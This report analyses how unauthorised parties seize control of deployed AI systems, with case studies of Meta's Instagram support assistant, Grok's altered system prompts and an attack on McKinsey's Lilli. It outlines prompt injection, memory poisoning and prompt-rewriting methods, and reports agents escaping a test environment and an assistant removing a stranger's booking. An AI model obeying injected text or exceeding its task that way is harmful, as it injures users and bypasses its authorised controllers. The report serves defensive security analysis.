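# Harm to users when an unauthorised party takes control of a deployed AI system

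## What it means to lose control of a deployed AI system

In January 2026, an attacker planted instructions where an AI system that sorted bug reports for the coding assistant Cline would read them. Thousands of computers ended up with a second AI agent, OpenClaw, which had full access to the machine and was installed without the owner's consent (Krebs on Security, 2026). An agent is an AI system that can act through tools such as email, files, payments or devices, as well as answer questions. Neither Cline's makers nor its users had given the attacker any right to instruct the system that sorted bug reports.

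Three parties normally have the right to direct a deployed AI system and are its authorised controllers: the provider that makes or runs it, any deploying organisation that builds a product on it, and the user, who may direct it within the limits the other two set. A takeover occurs when anyone else gains the power to direct the system or use its powers, in whole or in part. When counting victims, "user" also includes anyone who relies on the system, or whose account, data or home it can act on, even if they have never typed anything to it.

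Anthropic has published guidance on who may instruct its Claude models. The three "principals" are Anthropic, the operators that build products on Claude, and users, with trust usually decreasing in that order. Documents, search results and shared emails are not principals. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should treat them as information and keep following the user's instructions. Models in general do not reliably meet this aim. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US standards institute NIST, reports that about 400 participants made more than 250,000 attempts to redirect 13 leading models and succeeded at least once against each model.

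### Where control can be seized

The easiest way for an intruder to take control is through the text the model reads. In prompt injection, someone places text where a model will read it, so that the model follows it as if it came from an authorised controller. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's system to approve it for interview. An intruder can do this without a password, and can then use any tool the system can call while the text is in the model's context. The attack works by changing the model's behaviour, but the change may be only one extra action among many ordinary ones.

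Many assistants also store notes between conversations. An instruction that gets into these notes can remain there after the page or email that carried it is gone. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), a review of 66 studies, describes how hostile content returned by a tool distorts the model's reasoning, persists in memory, and later leads to an action that nobody authorised. This gives the intruder time, because although the assistant's behaviour still has to change at some point, the change may come so long afterwards that nobody connects it with the original text.

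The system prompt contains the standing instructions that a provider or deployer gives a model, and users usually do not see it. Anthropic wants Claude to treat an operator's instructions roughly as an employee treats those of a fairly trusted employer, and to follow reasonable ones even when the operator gives no reason. Anyone who rewrites the prompt gains that trust, and their instructions affect every user at once. The model's answers change, but it is still working normally, because it was trained to follow its system prompt.

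Weights are the numbers learned in training that determine how a model responds, and fine-tuning is further training that changes them. An intruder who can replace or fine-tune the weights of a deployed model can influence every answer it gives, and leaves no written instruction for an administrator to find. The change may affect only a few chosen subjects. Someone who only steals the weights can run a private copy, but the owner still controls the system that people use.

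An attacker who controls a system's software updates can take control without altering the model. An update installs new code on every machine that accepts it, with the same permissions as the old code. The assistant can keep answering as before while the added code does something else. Krebs on Security classes the Cline incident as a supply-chain attack, one that reaches victims through a supplier they already trust.

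A token is a digital credential that lets whoever holds it act as a given account or program. Agents need tokens to read a calendar or search a company's files. An intruder who copies one can collect the same data directly, without manipulating the model. Similarly, an intruder who takes control of a device that an AI system runs can use its camera, microphone or motors, while the system's conversation with its owner may sound the same as before.

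DSIT's *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024), an assessment commissioned by the UK's technology ministry, classes a flaw as AI-specific if it would not exist without the AI, and as an ordinary software flaw otherwise. By that test, injected text and altered weights are AI-specific problems, while stolen tokens and bad updates are not. Attacks on system prompts can involve both, because an intruder may reach a prompt through an ordinary database and then use the model to do the damage. The Instagram takeovers of 2026 involved an ordinary software flaw. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta's AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* (2026), Meta maintained that its AI support tool "functioned as intended" while a bug elsewhere in the code sent password resets to the wrong people. A provider that watches only for odd answers from its model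 would miss this kind of attack.

### The confused deputy

Computer security had a name for part of this problem, the "confused deputy", long before language models existed. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's customers could use a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, and could name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics on its own use in a system directory, so the engineers had given it permission to write files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system found that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the bills.

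Every part had worked as designed. Hardy traces the loss to the compiler having two sources of authority, the customer's and its own, and no way to state which it was using for a given file. A confused deputy is a program that someone induces to use its legitimate powers for them, when they lack those powers themselves. Tymshare first added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy favours using a "capability", a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. The customer could still type the name of the billing file but would have no capability for it to give the compiler.

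David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. They are a harder case than the Tymshare compiler, which received the file name through a separate slot, so its makers could always tell which words came from the customer. A language model receives the deployer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's web page as one run of text and predicts what should come next from all of it, so there is no internal boundary for a security rule to enforce. Databases once had a similar problem, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ran as a command. Engineers fixed it by sending commands and data separately, but David C sees no equivalent fix for language models. In his account, training a model to give priority to instructions and marking outside text as data both lower the odds of an attack without removing the weakness.

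He therefore advises designers to plan for the worst case, in which an attacker can do anything that direct access to the system's tools would allow. He likes a rule that came out of an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. An agent reading a stranger's email would then be unable to send money or open private files. The rule is sound, but it would make an assistant much less useful, because acting on incoming mail is a large part of what people want one for.

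### When every single action is permitted

The confused deputy problem explains how an intruder can use a program's powers, but not when an agent counts as hijacked. Li (2026), in *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior*, defines an agent as hijacked when something it reads or receives while working leads it beyond its assigned task, even though the user's account and the agent's own settings allow each individual step. Under an older NIST definition, an agent is hijacked when malicious instructions in data cause it to take "unintended, harmful actions". Li's definition depends on the task rather than on the attacker's method and the result, so an agent can be hijacked before anyone has noticed any damage.

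At supercomputing centres, researchers have begun to let agents diagnose failed jobs under the researchers' own accounts. Suppose a user who belongs to projects A and B asks an agent to find out why a job in project A crashed. An attacker has planted text in the log file that the agent must read, and the agent then opens project B's data or launches an unrelated job. The attacker has stolen no credentials and broken no file permissions. Because the agent acts under the user's account, the computer's records show permitted work by a legitimate member of both projects.

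Access controls miss this because they don't record what the user asked for. A login check establishes who the user is, file permissions determine what that user may open, and accounting records show which account used the computing time. A complete log of the agent's actions does not help much either, since it does not show whether a given action followed from the user's request or from the poisoned file. Software that watches for data leaving the network can also miss a leak because, as Li points out, the data may travel inside a normal, approved request to the company that hosts the model.

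Li proposes that systems record the task, label each piece of text with its source, and limit the agent to the resources the task needs. The paper sets out a position and a research plan, and does not measure how often such attacks succeed. It also leaves open how a user should state the scope of exploratory work. For example, a request to fix whatever is wrong with a program has no clear limits, so it is unclear which actions would count as hijacking.

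Hijacking in this sense is one of several forms of takeover. A thief who uses a stolen token to read someone's files has taken over the agent's powers without using any content to redirect the agent.

### Cases that resemble a takeover

A user who jailbreaks a chatbot talks it out of its limits for their own purposes. The provider may object and third parties may be harmed, but nobody has taken the system away from its user. The situation is different if the user is trying to get into someone else's account. The people who seized Instagram accounts, for example, were formally users of Meta's support assistant. The situation is also different if the user has pasted in a stranger's text without knowing what it would do.

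An AI system can also act against instructions with no outsider in control. *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (Tuquero, 2026) reports that in July 2026 around 700 OpenAI agents got out of a closed test environment and took part in an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, with no human directing them. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes an everyday case in which a man asked his AI assistant to move him up the waitlist for a gym class. The assistant found that the booking system let one customer cancel another's reservation, and it removed a stranger from the list, causing the same loss an intruder could have caused.

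The word "rogue" can describe both an agent that departs from its instructions on its own and one that has been hijacked. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Tuquero that agents may "go rogue" when they take actions that their original instructions did not set out, which is also true of a hijacked agent. Krebs on Security uses the same word for copies of OpenClaw that resulted from an attacker's work. An agent has been taken over if an unauthorised party directed it. This test is hard to apply when the direction comes from another agent's message, which Li lists among the channels for hijacking, because there may be no person behind the message.

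An unwelcome change by a system's rightful owner is not a takeover if the owner was entitled to make it. A provider may alter a system in ways that its users dislike or cannot see, and the effect on them can be as bad as anything an intruder would do. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, criticises Anthropic's guidance for keeping ultimate authority with the company while leaving the implications for developers and users "thinly specified". But Anthropic holds that operators cannot override certain things that users are entitled to, so an operator that did so would be acting without authority on that point. An employee who uses valid access to make a change that the company never approved has also taken over the system, although it can be very hard for outsiders to tell a private act from a company decision.

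### Kinds of harm and grades of evidence

An intruder who takes over an agent that can pay bills can send a user's money to the wrong person, and one who takes over an agent on a supercomputer can use up a research group's allocation of computing time. Intruders can also invade users' privacy by reading their messages and files or watching them through a camera. They can lock users out of their accounts and impersonate them. False advice is probably the hardest of these harms to notice, because a person who gets a wrong answer from a familiar assistant has little reason to suspect that a stranger chose it. Abusive or frightening output can distress users, as can the discovery that somebody was listening. If the system moves a machine, an intruder could also physically injure users.

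The evidence for such harm varies widely in strength, so this report sorts cases into three grades. Harm is realised when users were hurt. It is demonstrated when researchers have produced the effect under test conditions, which proves that an attack can work but doesn't measure how many users it has hurt. It is possible when an intruder had access but no abuse is known. A threat that people have only raised as a concern receives no grade.

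The published record mixes real attacks with proofs of concept. DSIT collected 23 case studies that included both, and named the shortage of real cases as a limitation. Baek and colleagues similarly separate threats that researchers have only described from those they have tested. They examined 22 studies that ran a concrete attack on an agent and released material for others to inspect. Most of that evidence concerns prompts, memory and tools in single-agent systems. Attacks that persist over time, or that work through the relationship between an agent and a person, received less attention. Baek and colleagues caution that this pattern describes the studies they selected and may not hold for the whole field.

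Different harms from a single incident can also have different grades. In the Instagram case, the loss of accounts is realised harm, but the loss of privacy is only possible harm because, according to The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts*, Meta does not know which information the intruders viewed.

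## Instagram accounts taken through Meta's AI support assistant, 2026

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had long faced complaints from people who lost access to their accounts and could not reach a person for help. Meta responded with an AI support assistant. In December 2025, it was testing the assistant on Facebook and only exploring whether to bring it to its other apps, according to its post *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025).

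On 19 March 2026, Meta began a wide rollout of its AI support assistant on Facebook and Instagram (Meta, 2026). The company said the assistant would take actions as well as give advice. It could reset passwords and change profile settings on Facebook, and would do so on Instagram "in the future". Meta had already started offering the assistant on both apps to people who could not log in, in "select cases" in the United States and Canada. By late May, Meta's product page, *Customer support*, advertised password resets without distinguishing between the two apps.

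### From the first intrusions to the shutdown

Meta's entry in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, 44 days later. Outsiders may have known of the flaw earlier. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) cites a report that Telegram users had been discussing it since March. The New York Times article *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) dates the hackers' discovery of the flaw to May in its syndicated text but to March in a photo caption. GigaLaw's summary of the article, *Hackers Exploit Instagram Bug to Change Passwords for 34,000 Accounts*, also gives March. May is hard to reconcile with Meta's date of 17 April for the breach. The exposure window, from when a takeover first became possible until Meta closed the flaw,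 was therefore at least 44 days, and at least two months if the March reports are right.

Meta does not explain in its notices how it found the flaw. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that instructions for exploiting it were spreading through several Telegram channels on the Sunday Meta found it. Security researchers were also flagging the takeovers on X that weekend. The timing suggests that Meta learned of the flaw from this publicity rather than from its own monitoring.

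That is a little surprising, because Meta had described another AI system in its March announcement as good at spotting takeovers. In Meta's example, the system stopped one after noticing a login from a new location, a changed password and an edited profile, each of which might have looked harmless alone. The Instagram intruders also changed passwords and often edited profiles, but they reportedly made their requests appear to come from the victim's area, which may have hidden the change of location. It is also unclear whether the system covered Instagram at the time.

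The first press report, 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, came out on Monday 1 June. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, wrote on X the same day that the company had resolved the issue. On Tuesday more users reported losing their accounts, and members of the Telegram channels claimed that the method still worked, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. These reports leave some doubt about when the harm stopped, but they do not show that the flaw was still open, since some owners may only have noticed on Tuesday that their accounts had been taken earlier.

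Meta sent notices to state attorneys general on Friday 5 June, as breach-notice laws require. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), its letter to Nebraska's attorney general, describes the company's response. On the day of discovery, Meta disabled the support tool, which took the faulty code out of use, and cancelled every outstanding reset link the code had produced. These steps prevented new break-ins but did not remove intruders who already had access. Meta therefore required new proof of identity from anyone trying to enter a potentially affected account, and told the owners to choose new passwords.

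Some owners received warnings of suspicious activity in the first days of June. In its Maine entry, Meta gave 19 June as the date it formally notified users, nearly three weeks after finding the flaw. Meta did not offer them identity theft protection.

### The missing check

Account recovery is hard to secure because the person asking for help cannot log in, which is how users normally prove who they are. Services usually send a link or code to an email address or phone number that the owner registered earlier, because whoever can read messages sent there is probably the owner. Meta also had other options, including an optional video selfie that it had described in December as a further way to verify identity.

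Instagram's recovery tool let the person asking for help supply an email address and did not properly verify that the address belonged to the account. A stranger could therefore receive a reset link for someone else's account and choose a new password. The hackers published a video of this on Telegram. According to eWeek's *Meta AI Support Exploit Hijacks Obama White House Instagram Account*, TechCrunch verified that the inbox in the video had received the code.

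Two-factor authentication (2FA) requires a second proof of identity at login, usually a code from the owner's phone or an app. An intruder could use the recovery tool to replace the password, but not to get past this second step. Engadget and The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* at first reported that 2FA had not helped. Meta contradicted this in its notice, and so did the hackers, who said their method failed against every account with a second factor. The early reports were probably wrong, since Meta and the hackers had no obvious reason to tell the same story. Krebs on Security concluded that even a code sent by text message, the weakest form of 2FA Instagram offers, would likely have blocked the attack.

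Two-factor authentication (2FA) is optional on Instagram, and the people who lost their accounts had not turned it on. But nothing in Meta's description of the flaw suggests that they had disclosed a password or clicked on a malicious link.

### What the figures count

Meta listed 20,225 people in its filing with Maine. According to SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse*, these were users without 2FA whose passwords someone had reset through the tool and whose accounts an unauthorised person had probably entered. Meta calls the count an upper bound because some of the resets may have come from real owners who had forgotten their passwords. The first report of the filing, Whittaker's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (2026), mistakenly presented this maximum as a minimum by writing "at least" 20,225 people.

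The larger figure, roughly 34,000, comes from internal Meta documents seen by the New York Times. Isaac and Tan describe these accounts as "affected" and report that intruders breached 20,000 of them, which matches the number of break-ins in Meta's filing. They do not explain what happened to the other 14,000. A plausible explanation is that intruders reset the passwords on those accounts but could not get past 2FA. GigaLaw's headline, in which hackers changed the passwords of all 34,000 accounts, fits this explanation. If it is right, the owners of those 14,000 accounts kept their messages private but had passwords that no longer worked, and Meta's filing does not count them. The 20,225 would then be the maximum number of break-ins, but not the maximum number of people affected by the flaw.

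Where these people live is also uncertain. Claim Depot's *Meta Data Breach Impacts 20,225 U.S. Instagram Users* (2026) places them all in the United States, but Maine's form requires only the total number of persons affected. Meta counted 30 users in Maine and 37 in Nebraska, which together have about 3.4 million inhabitants. At that rate, the United States would have around 7,000 victims. Two small states are a weak basis for an estimate, but it suggests that many of the 20,225 were outside the country.

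### What happened to the accounts

An intruder who entered an account could do most of what its owner could. According to Meta, the exposed material included direct messages, photos, phone numbers, email addresses, dates of birth, activity history and any linked services. The intruder could also post as the owner or take the username.

Short Instagram usernames, claimed when the service was new, are bought and sold. The Next Web reports that hackers on Telegram were advertising usernames that were common first names or the names of countries. Buyers include cryptocurrency promoters and political operatives, according to Isaac and Tan. The group behind the Telegram video boasted that its stolen names were worth more than half a million dollars, which nobody else has confirmed. Intruders took over more than 3,500 accounts and changed their usernames, which is firmer evidence of theft than the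 group's boast. These were over a sixth of the accounts they breached. A Meta spokesperson told Gizmodo that the company had restored people's access, but did not mention whether they had got their old usernames back (*Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached*).

The best-known victims suffered mainly from impersonation. Intruders used the account of John Bentivegna, chief master sergeant of the US Space Force, to post pro-Iranian messages comparing the war in Iran with American involvement in Vietnam. Insults to President Trump and a claim that the White House was "under Shiite control" appeared on the Obama White House account, which had been dormant since 2017. Meta confirmed that this account was hacked but disputed that the support assistant was used, so the case may not be an example of this flaw. The internal documents also list the home security company SimpliSafe.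 404 Media reported that the account of the beauty retailer Sephora was taken over at about the same time, but the public evidence for this case is weaker.

Jane Wong, a security researcher who used to work for Meta, has given the fullest account by a victim. CPO Magazine quotes her as saying that her password changed without her knowledge, that she saw repeated reset attempts over a day, and that the app kept logging her out. She told Reuters that getting the account back took five to ten minutes. Her experience may not be typical, because other users told 404 Media that they had no way to take their problem to a human. They had to rely on a support system that included the assistant through which the intruder had gained access.

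Meta says it does not know what personal information, if any, the intruders looked at. It also cannot fully separate intruders from owners, as its upper bound shows. Both gaps probably exist because Instagram's systems treated an intruder as the owner once they had reset the password and logged in, and a stranger reading old messages leaves much the same trace as an owner doing so. Users may therefore never find out whether an intruder read their private conversations.

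### The dispute over the cause

Meta says its AI was not at fault. According to its letter to Nebraska, the support tool worked properly, and the bug was in "a separate code path" that should have compared the two email addresses. A Meta spokesperson told Gizmodo that back-end checks had failed and that "it wasn't due to the AI agent itself".

Outside specialists blamed the design. In *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Khaleej Times, Brian Westnedge of the security firm Red Sift said Meta had given the model "privileged actions without privileged access controls". Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance also saw the safeguards on what an AI system may do as the main concern. Other comments attributed more of the problem to the model. Experts told Reuters that such systems remain open to prompt injection,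 and Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that chatbots are as vulnerable to persuasion and trickery as human support staff.

The evidence that this was a prompt injection is weak. In the video that 404 Media described, the hacker uses the channel Meta opened for its users, falsely claims the account is his, and asks for a new email address on it. He hides no instructions and doesn't try to override the assistant's rules. The programmer Simon Willison thought the attack hardly qualified as an injection (Willison (2026)). An ordinary web form that lacked the same check would have sent the hacker the same link, which supports Meta's claim that the language model did nothing unusual.

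Meta's defence is still weaker than it appears, because it makes little sense to call the tool sound and only its surroundings defective. The tool existed to return accounts to their owners, and without a working check it could not distinguish an owner from a thief. Meta's repair plan also fits Westnedge's diagnosis. The company intends to make the recovery process compare the email address with the account's records before any reset begins, and to relaunch the tool only after that change. Both sides are largely describing the same gap, but Meta's wording implies that its engineers had built a check that broke, whereas Westnedge's implies that they never built one adequate for the power they had given the tool. Outsiders would need the code or its history to determine which account is right.

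Meta and the hackers also disagree about what happened before the password changed. Meta says the system sent a reset link to an unfamiliar address, while the hackers say the assistant first agreed to attach that address to the account. If the hackers are right, the model accepted a change to the account's records, and its instructions about such requests are relevant. Neither the video nor TechCrunch's confirmation shows which part of the system made the decision.

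The Next Web argues that a human agent would have verified the caller's identity. A careful agent would have, but human support workers also fall for impersonators, and thieves had previously stolen usernames by bribing telecom staff. The automated tool made the theft faster and easier. It typically answered requests within five seconds, according to Meta's launch announcement, and the method needed so little skill that one video was enough to teach it.

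### A takeover of one power

The intruders gained the use of only one of the assistant's powers, issuing password resets, for one account at a time. This counts as a partial takeover of the assistant because Meta had not entitled them to use that power on other people's accounts. There is no sign that they tampered with its system prompt or weights, and a user who asked it about notification settings in May would presumably have got the answer Meta intended. The intruders' control of the accounts lasted longer, continuing after the conversation with the assistant had ended.

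In this respect the intruders resemble the Tymshare customer who got the compiler to overwrite the billing file. Willison and Bista's rule would have helped on Instagram. An unverified visitor has no right to decide where an account's reset link goes, so under the rule the assistant would have had no such right while dealing with one. Recovery tools cannot follow the rule fully, because they have to do something for people who are not logged in, but they can limit that to sending a message to an address already on file.

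The number of reset links sent to addresses that the accounts had never used would have been a more useful sign of this kind of abuse than the assistant's conversation logs. In the logs, the intruders' requests would have resembled those of thousands of people with a genuine login problem. Meta evidently had some of the records needed to count such links, since it compiled a list of affected users within five days of finding the flaw.

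### After the shutdown

Meta shut down less than some reports implied. According to the internal documents that Isaac and Tan saw, it decided to "leave all products on" and pause a single experiment, "IG Forgot Password Chat", so every other route to the assistant stayed open. Meta calls the disabled tool High Touch Support in its letters to the attorneys general. It is unclear from the public documents how that tool, the paused experiment and the Meta AI support assistant are related. They may all be the same login-help feature that Meta was testing in March. If the flaw was confined to that feature, keeping the rest running was defensible, but Meta was still reviewing its other recovery tools for similar problems when it wrote to the attorneys general.

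Meta also credited its AI agents with a 30% rise in the number of people in the United States and Canada who recovered hacked accounts last year, Isaac and Tan report. In its December post, Meta made the slightly different claim that the "relative success rate" of recovery rose by more than 30%. It did not give the starting rate, and a rise from 10% to 14% would fit that description. Meta published the figure before it rolled out the assistant on Instagram, so the figure does not measure how well the assistant worked there. Still, if Meta abandoned automated help altogether, people locked out by other criminals would lose the benefit of faster recovery.

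At least three states, Maine, Nebraska and Vermont, received Meta's notice, but none is known to have taken action over it. No lawsuit over the incident is known to have been filed either, and Class Action U's *Meta Instagram AI Support Tool Data Breach*, a page aimed at potential plaintiffs, names no case. An earlier ruling suggests that such a suit could be difficult. In January 2026, four months before Meta found the flaw, a federal judge in California dismissed all the claims of a proposed class of Facebook users whose accounts hackers had seized and misused. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Claims in Hacked Facebook Account Class Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs had failed to identify any promise in Meta's terms of service that the company had broken, though the judge allowed them to try again. The Instagram victims could point to a specific bug that Meta has admitted, but they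 might also have to identify a promise that the company broke.

Meta has not publicly announced a relaunch of the recovery tool. In August, Meta (2026) began giving developers who build on its platforms access to a different AI assistant, which explains how to obtain permissions and complete business verification. All of these developers were due to have access by mid-September.

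## Changed instructions: Grok in 2025 and McKinsey's Lilli in 2026

The Instagram intruders used one power of Meta's assistant, for one account at a time, whereas anyone who rewrites a system prompt can change the answers that every user gets. The software puts the prompt before each conversation, so an edit takes effect with the next one. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, point out that operators can make such a change instantly by editing text, without retraining the model or releasing new code. Users don't have to install anything and cannot see that the prompt has changed.

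Training a model to rank its system prompt above web pages and other fetched text helps protect it against prompt injection. This training may also give more power to whoever controls the system prompt, because the model would rank a malicious instruction there highest.

Most providers keep their prompts confidential and tell their models not to reveal them. Neumann and colleagues warn that users may then blame the model itself for behaviour that comes from the prompt. Quick prompt edits can also help fix problems. When GPT-4o became too flattering, OpenAI edited its system prompt to reduce the flattery.

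### Two changes to Grok

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, a chatbot that people can use privately or call into public conversations on X, Musk's social network. In February 2025, users found that someone had told Grok to ignore all sources that mention Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. The instruction appeared in the model's reasoning, which users could display with a setting.

Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder and its head of engineering, confirmed the edit on 23 February. He said an employee who had worked at OpenAI "pushed the change without asking", according to a report quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog. Babuschkin told users that xAI had reversed the change once users reported it, in posts covered by The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025). In a post he later deleted, he also wrote that xAI deliberately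 left its prompts unprotected so that users could see what it asked Grok to do.

According to xAI, the second change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May and affected the version of Grok that replies to posts on X. Users who asked about unrelated subjects received passages about "white genocide", a far-right conspiracy theory concerning white farmers in South Africa. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists questions about a wrestling match, a baseball player's salary and the number of times HBO had renamed its streaming service. Another user had asked about a picture of a dog. When people pointed out that its answers were off topic, Grok apologised but then returned to the subject of South Africa.

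Aric Toler, a New York Times reporter, documented the pattern the same day, and CNBC and Gizmodo confirmed it independently. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the replies continued for several hours. xAI's statement gave the time of the edit but not the time of the repair, so only the start of the exposure is clear. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), X appears to have deleted the replies systematically, which would have spared later readers but makes it harder for outsiders to count the people affected.

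This is realised harm of a limited kind, since unwanted and misleading answers reached real users. Nobody has measured how many people believed them.

Grok's answers about its instructions are weak evidence because they conflicted. CNBC received the answer that nobody had programmed it to promote "white genocide", but other users received the answer that it had instructions to treat the claim as real. The February instruction is better established because Babuschkin confirmed it.

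### Who changed the prompt in May

xAI published its explanation on the evening of Thursday 15 May, US time. The statement, reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, blames "an unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Someone had "circumvented" the company's code review, the process in which colleagues check a change before it goes live. xAI did not name the person or describe any disciplinary action. It did not even directly call the person an employee, although it promised to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, which strongly implies it.

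The company is the only known source for this account. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* states as fact that a staff member acted alone, but offers no separate evidence. Other observers suspected Musk, who had repeatedly promoted claims about white genocide, or people close to him, but the evidence for this is circumstantial. The clumsiness of the edit is equally consistent with a hasty decision by one employee and a hasty order from a superior.

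A record showing which account made the edit and who approved it could help to settle whether an employee acted alone or management asked for the change. xAI is not known to have released one. Users received the same answers either way, but an insider took over Grok's public replies only if the employee acted alone. If management asked for the change, there was no takeover, and xAI altered its own product and then misdescribed what it had done.

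Babuschkin complained that the employee who changed the prompt in February had not asked him for confirmation, which suggests that one person could change the live prompt without anyone's approval. In May, xAI said that somebody had bypassed its review process. If both accounts are true, the company lost control of the prompt twice in three months and had not strengthened its controls enough after the first incident.

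The cause of another answer is less clear. On 15 May, Grok suggested that the established figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust might have been manipulated for political reasons. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reports that the company attributed this answer to the same unauthorised change. But The Decoder wrote on 19 May that xAI had not clarified whether the answer and the change were connected. It suggested that the altered prompt had told Grok to doubt "mainstream narratives" in general, and that Grok had applied this to the Holocaust.

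Another possible explanation is that xAI's own approved instructions contributed to the answer. Newsday quotes the prompt that xAI published after the incident, in which the company told Grok to be "extremely skeptical" and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media.

### Whether xAI kept its promises

xAI promised three remedies, which IT-Online gives in the company's words. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could review every change. It would add checks to stop employees from modifying the prompt without review. And it would set up a team, working around the clock, to respond to bad answers that its automated systems had missed.

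Less than two months later, a failure tested all three promised controls. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated code that fed into the Grok bot on X. Grok then praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI paused the bot's replies the next evening, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The company said it had mistakenly let an outdated instruction into the prompt. The incident was therefore not a takeover, but the controls should have helped to prevent or shorten it.

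The monitoring evidently did not work well. Wccftech reports that, by xAI's own figure, the faulty update stayed active for 16 hours. Members of Congress later wrote to Musk that Grok had repeated a trope popular with neo-Nazis more than 100 times in one hour. A team watching the bot day and night should have noticed that. Either xAI had not yet set up the team, or the team missed the problem or could not act quickly.

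The published prompts were also incomplete. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI had updated its public instructions over the 4 July weekend to tell Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. But in its later apology, xAI blamed different wording, including a line about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found that this line had never appeared in the published history. He thought xAI should automatically update the public copy whenever it deployed a new prompt, because its manual process was "clearly not adequate for the job".

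Much less is public about the review process. The July instruction reached Grok through code outside the bot itself, so reviewers may have approved the update, or the new checks may not have covered that code. On 21 July, 14 senators and two members of the House wrote to xAI to ask what "checks and measures" it had introduced after May, and whether it had used different processes for the May and July updates (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2025). They asked for a reply by 11 August. No public reply from xAI is known.

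xAI's promise to publish Grok's prompts had some value while the company kept it. Neumann and colleagues used the public history to trace several edits between 9 and 15 July, in which xAI removed the "politically incorrect" instruction, restored a version of it, and then told Grok not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. The old prompts also allowed The New York Times to run a test that nobody outside the company could have run without them. It tried old versions of the prompt on 41 political questions and found that by 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions.

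*Don't Change My View (2025)*, a study of how to detect ideological bias in language models, used xAI's published Grok 4 prompt as its neutral baseline. Such tests depend on the published prompt matching the one users get, and in early July the two did not match.

In November 2025, xAI was still more open about its system prompts than most of its rivals. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) reported that xAI regularly released the full text of its prompts, and found no such disclosure for frontier systems from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. Anthropic had been publishing the prompts for its Claude apps since August 2024.

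The updates seem to have stopped soon afterwards. In September 2026, xAI's GitHub page showed that the company had last updated its Grok prompts on 18 November 2025, although it had changed three other code repositories that month. The prompts are unlikely to have stayed the same for ten months, given how often xAI edited them in 2025. Willison (2026) wrote in April that Anthropic was the only major AI company publishing the prompts for its user-facing chat systems, so he evidently no longer counted xAI.

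xAI therefore kept the promise to publish for about six months, with at least one serious gap, and then appears to have let it lapse. A full set of prompts would not have been a complete safeguard in any case. The Decoder reports tests from April 2025 in which Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, even though xAI said the prompt had not changed. The outlet suspected fine-tuning or some other control that the prompts would not reveal.

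### The intrusion into Lilli

The consulting firm McKinsey launched an internal assistant called Lilli in 2023. Consultants use it to search the firm's past research, analyse documents and prepare work for clients. More than 70% of the firm's 43,000-plus employees have adopted it, according to *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* by CodeWall, a start-up that sells automated security testing.

On 28 February 2026, CodeWall set an AI agent to attack Lilli. The agent had no password or inside information, but CodeWall says that within two hours the agent could read and write to the live database. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that the attack cost about $20 in model fees. The agent had found a part of the system that did not require a login and was open to SQL injection, a long-known database weakness. McKinsey's own scanners had missed the flaw, which was in an unusual place.

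CodeWall says that 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts were exposed. It also says Lilli's system prompts were in the same database, so an intruder could have rewritten them without releasing new code. Press reports and commentators describe 95 writable system prompts, but CodeWall counts 95 "configs", which include both prompts and model settings. Fewer than 95 prompts may therefore have been writable, though changing one widely used prompt could have affected thousands of consultants.

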